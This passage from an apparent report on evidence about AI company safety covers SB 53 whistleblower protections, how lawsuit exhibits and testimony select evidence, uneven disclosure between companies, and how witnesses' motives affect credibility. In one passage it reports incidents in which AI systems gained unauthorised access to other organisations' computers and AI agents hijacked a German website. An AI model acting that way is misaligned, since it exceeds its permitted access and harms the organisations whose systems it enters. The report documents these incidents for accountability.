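Before SB 53, California's whistleblower law did little for people worried about an AI practice that was dangerous but legal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the new law helps in two ways.

The law expands what employees can report in two ways. First, any employee can tell the authorities that a company has broken its safety framework or made a misleading statement about it, and the company may not retaliate. Second, staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the board every quarter.

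These rules might have helped Aschenbrenner, who could offer only his opinion that his company's security was poor. Developers must now describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased models from theft, so an employee who reasonably believed that the company was ignoring that part of its framework could report a breach of the law.

The law does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so Jan Leike's posts and the 2024 open letter would have been just as risky under it. It also does not list outside evaluators among the people staff may safely tell. That matters to Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR. Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, generally have no protection. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a dismissed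 employee can also sue for damages.

EU law, as written, offers broader protection. Its whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, protects contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. It also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or when the authorities have failed to act on a report. It is uncertain how much the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco, because EU countries apply it through their own national laws.

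### Lawyers choose the exhibits

Most of the documents from Musk's lawsuit became public because a lawyer thought they would help one side. If a company had properly reviewed 95 releases and skipped review for five others, its opponent would show the jury the five. Those exhibits would prove that the company skipped five reviews, but they would be very misleading about how often it did so.

Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* collects highlights from thousands of pages that the court unsealed before the trial. Several come from a filing by Musk's lawyers rather than from the original documents. In one passage, the lawyers quote Microsoft's hope that a smaller investment would "press OpenAI to commercialize" and add that this contradicted OpenAI's founding principles. Only the four quoted words are evidence of what Microsoft wanted, because the rest of the passage is the lawyers'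 argument.

Extracts from testimony also need careful reading. Tasha McCauley answered yes when a lawyer listed six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to Altman's dismissal. The incidents included the test of GPT-4 in India and Altman's statement that the safety board had approved three new features. Her answers are good evidence of why she voted to dismiss him, but weaker evidence that every incident happened as the lawyer described it. On GPT-4 Turbo, she said she had seen screenshots, so she was relying on material that others had collected.

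Testimony sometimes reveals that a better document exists. Toner testified that the directors learned of Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund through an email exchange, which Adam D'Angelo started after people at a dinner asked him how the fund worked. Those emails could show whether Altman had told the board earlier, but they do not seem to be public. Toner's sworn account makes concealment more likely, but she also made the original claim, so the claim remains unverifiable.

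In court, the other side can insist on showing more of a document when an extract would mislead, but newspaper readers can't demand to see more. Leakers and companies also select what they release, as OpenAI did when it gave journalists a single memo about its October 2026 dismissals.

### Companies that nobody sued

OpenAI's failings are better documented than its competitors' partly because Musk sued it. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that although OpenAI won, "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" remained in the public record. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have not had to publish a comparable set of executives' private messages about safety.

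If two companies each have ten safety lapses, and a lawsuit exposes five at one while journalists expose one at the other, the first will look five times as careless to the public.

Events in 2026 showed that a company's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, according to Mission Local. A reader comparing the companies a few weeks earlier might have concluded that only OpenAI had this problem. OpenAI's own disclosures were also incomplete, since Reuters later connected the company with a May incident in which AI agents had hijacked a German website.

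These records can't show whether all AI companies were equally careless. Most signers of the 2024 open letter came from OpenAI, which might mean that OpenAI treated safety worse or that its staff were more willing to speak. A fair comparison would need similar access to each company's records. Compulsory reports could eventually give at least officials some of that access.

### Conversations that leave no record

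Some evidence never existed in publishable form. WilmerHale's lawyers briefed two directors orally, and Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing when it fired him. A search for documents about either conversation could find nothing even if the critics were entirely right.

Disappearing messages cause a similar problem, though copies sometimes survive. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email, but a copy became an exhibit. Once an American company can foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant messages. If it destroys them to keep them out of the case, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. But nobody has to write down a conversation. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions of safety documents for five years, but it does not require them to take or keep notes of the meetings at which executives discussed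 those documents.

### When motive matters

Nearly everyone who has spoken about OpenAI had something to gain or lose. Some critics, such as Mira Murati and Todor Markov, went on to competing companies. But former staff often keep their OpenAI equity, so damaging the company can cost them money. Executives and current staff also hold equity, and they have had strong reasons to reassure investors since OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026. Current employees who criticise the company risk their jobs and future equity, which makes their criticism more credible, although staying anonymous reduces that risk.

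Sutskever also had a large financial stake in OpenAI. Heath reports messages from November 2023 in which an OpenAI executive estimated that buying out the staff's equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. Sutskever had just voted to dismiss Altman with about $4 billion of his own at risk, so he was probably sincere. But he got much of his information from Murati, and his sincerity does not make up for that.

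Former staff may keep quiet about confidential material because of the legal risk, and a company facing lawsuits has reason to word its denials narrowly. For example, OpenAI said in 2024 that it had never taken anyone's vested equity, which did not contradict the accusation that it had threatened to.

Motive matters most when a claim depends on one person's word. Suppose a neutral witness would report a conversation 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. A witness with a grudge might report it 30 per cent of the time if it had not happened.

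$$\frac{80}{5} = 16 \qquad \frac{80}{30} \approx 2.7$$

For a reader who starts at even odds, the neutral witness would raise belief in the claim to about 94 per cent and the resentful one to about 73. The resentful witness is still useful, but needs support from someone else. Under this report's rules, a witness's motive can keep a claim from being rated "confirmed" but cannot refute it, because people with grudges also tell the truth.

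Two witnesses with the same motive may also be wrong in the same direction. Toner and Shivon Zilis both had reasons to make Altman look bad. Their claim about the ChatGPT launch is still confirmed, because OpenAI could easily have disproved it if it were false.

When both sides accept a document as genuine, the motives of the person who released it do not affect what it records. Whoever gave OpenAI's exit agreements to Vox may have hated the company, but the agreements still contain the threat to employees' equity. Documents rarely settle what people knew or intended, however. Jason Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo does not show whether Altman was lying or mistaken, so the answer still depends partly on how credible each witness is.
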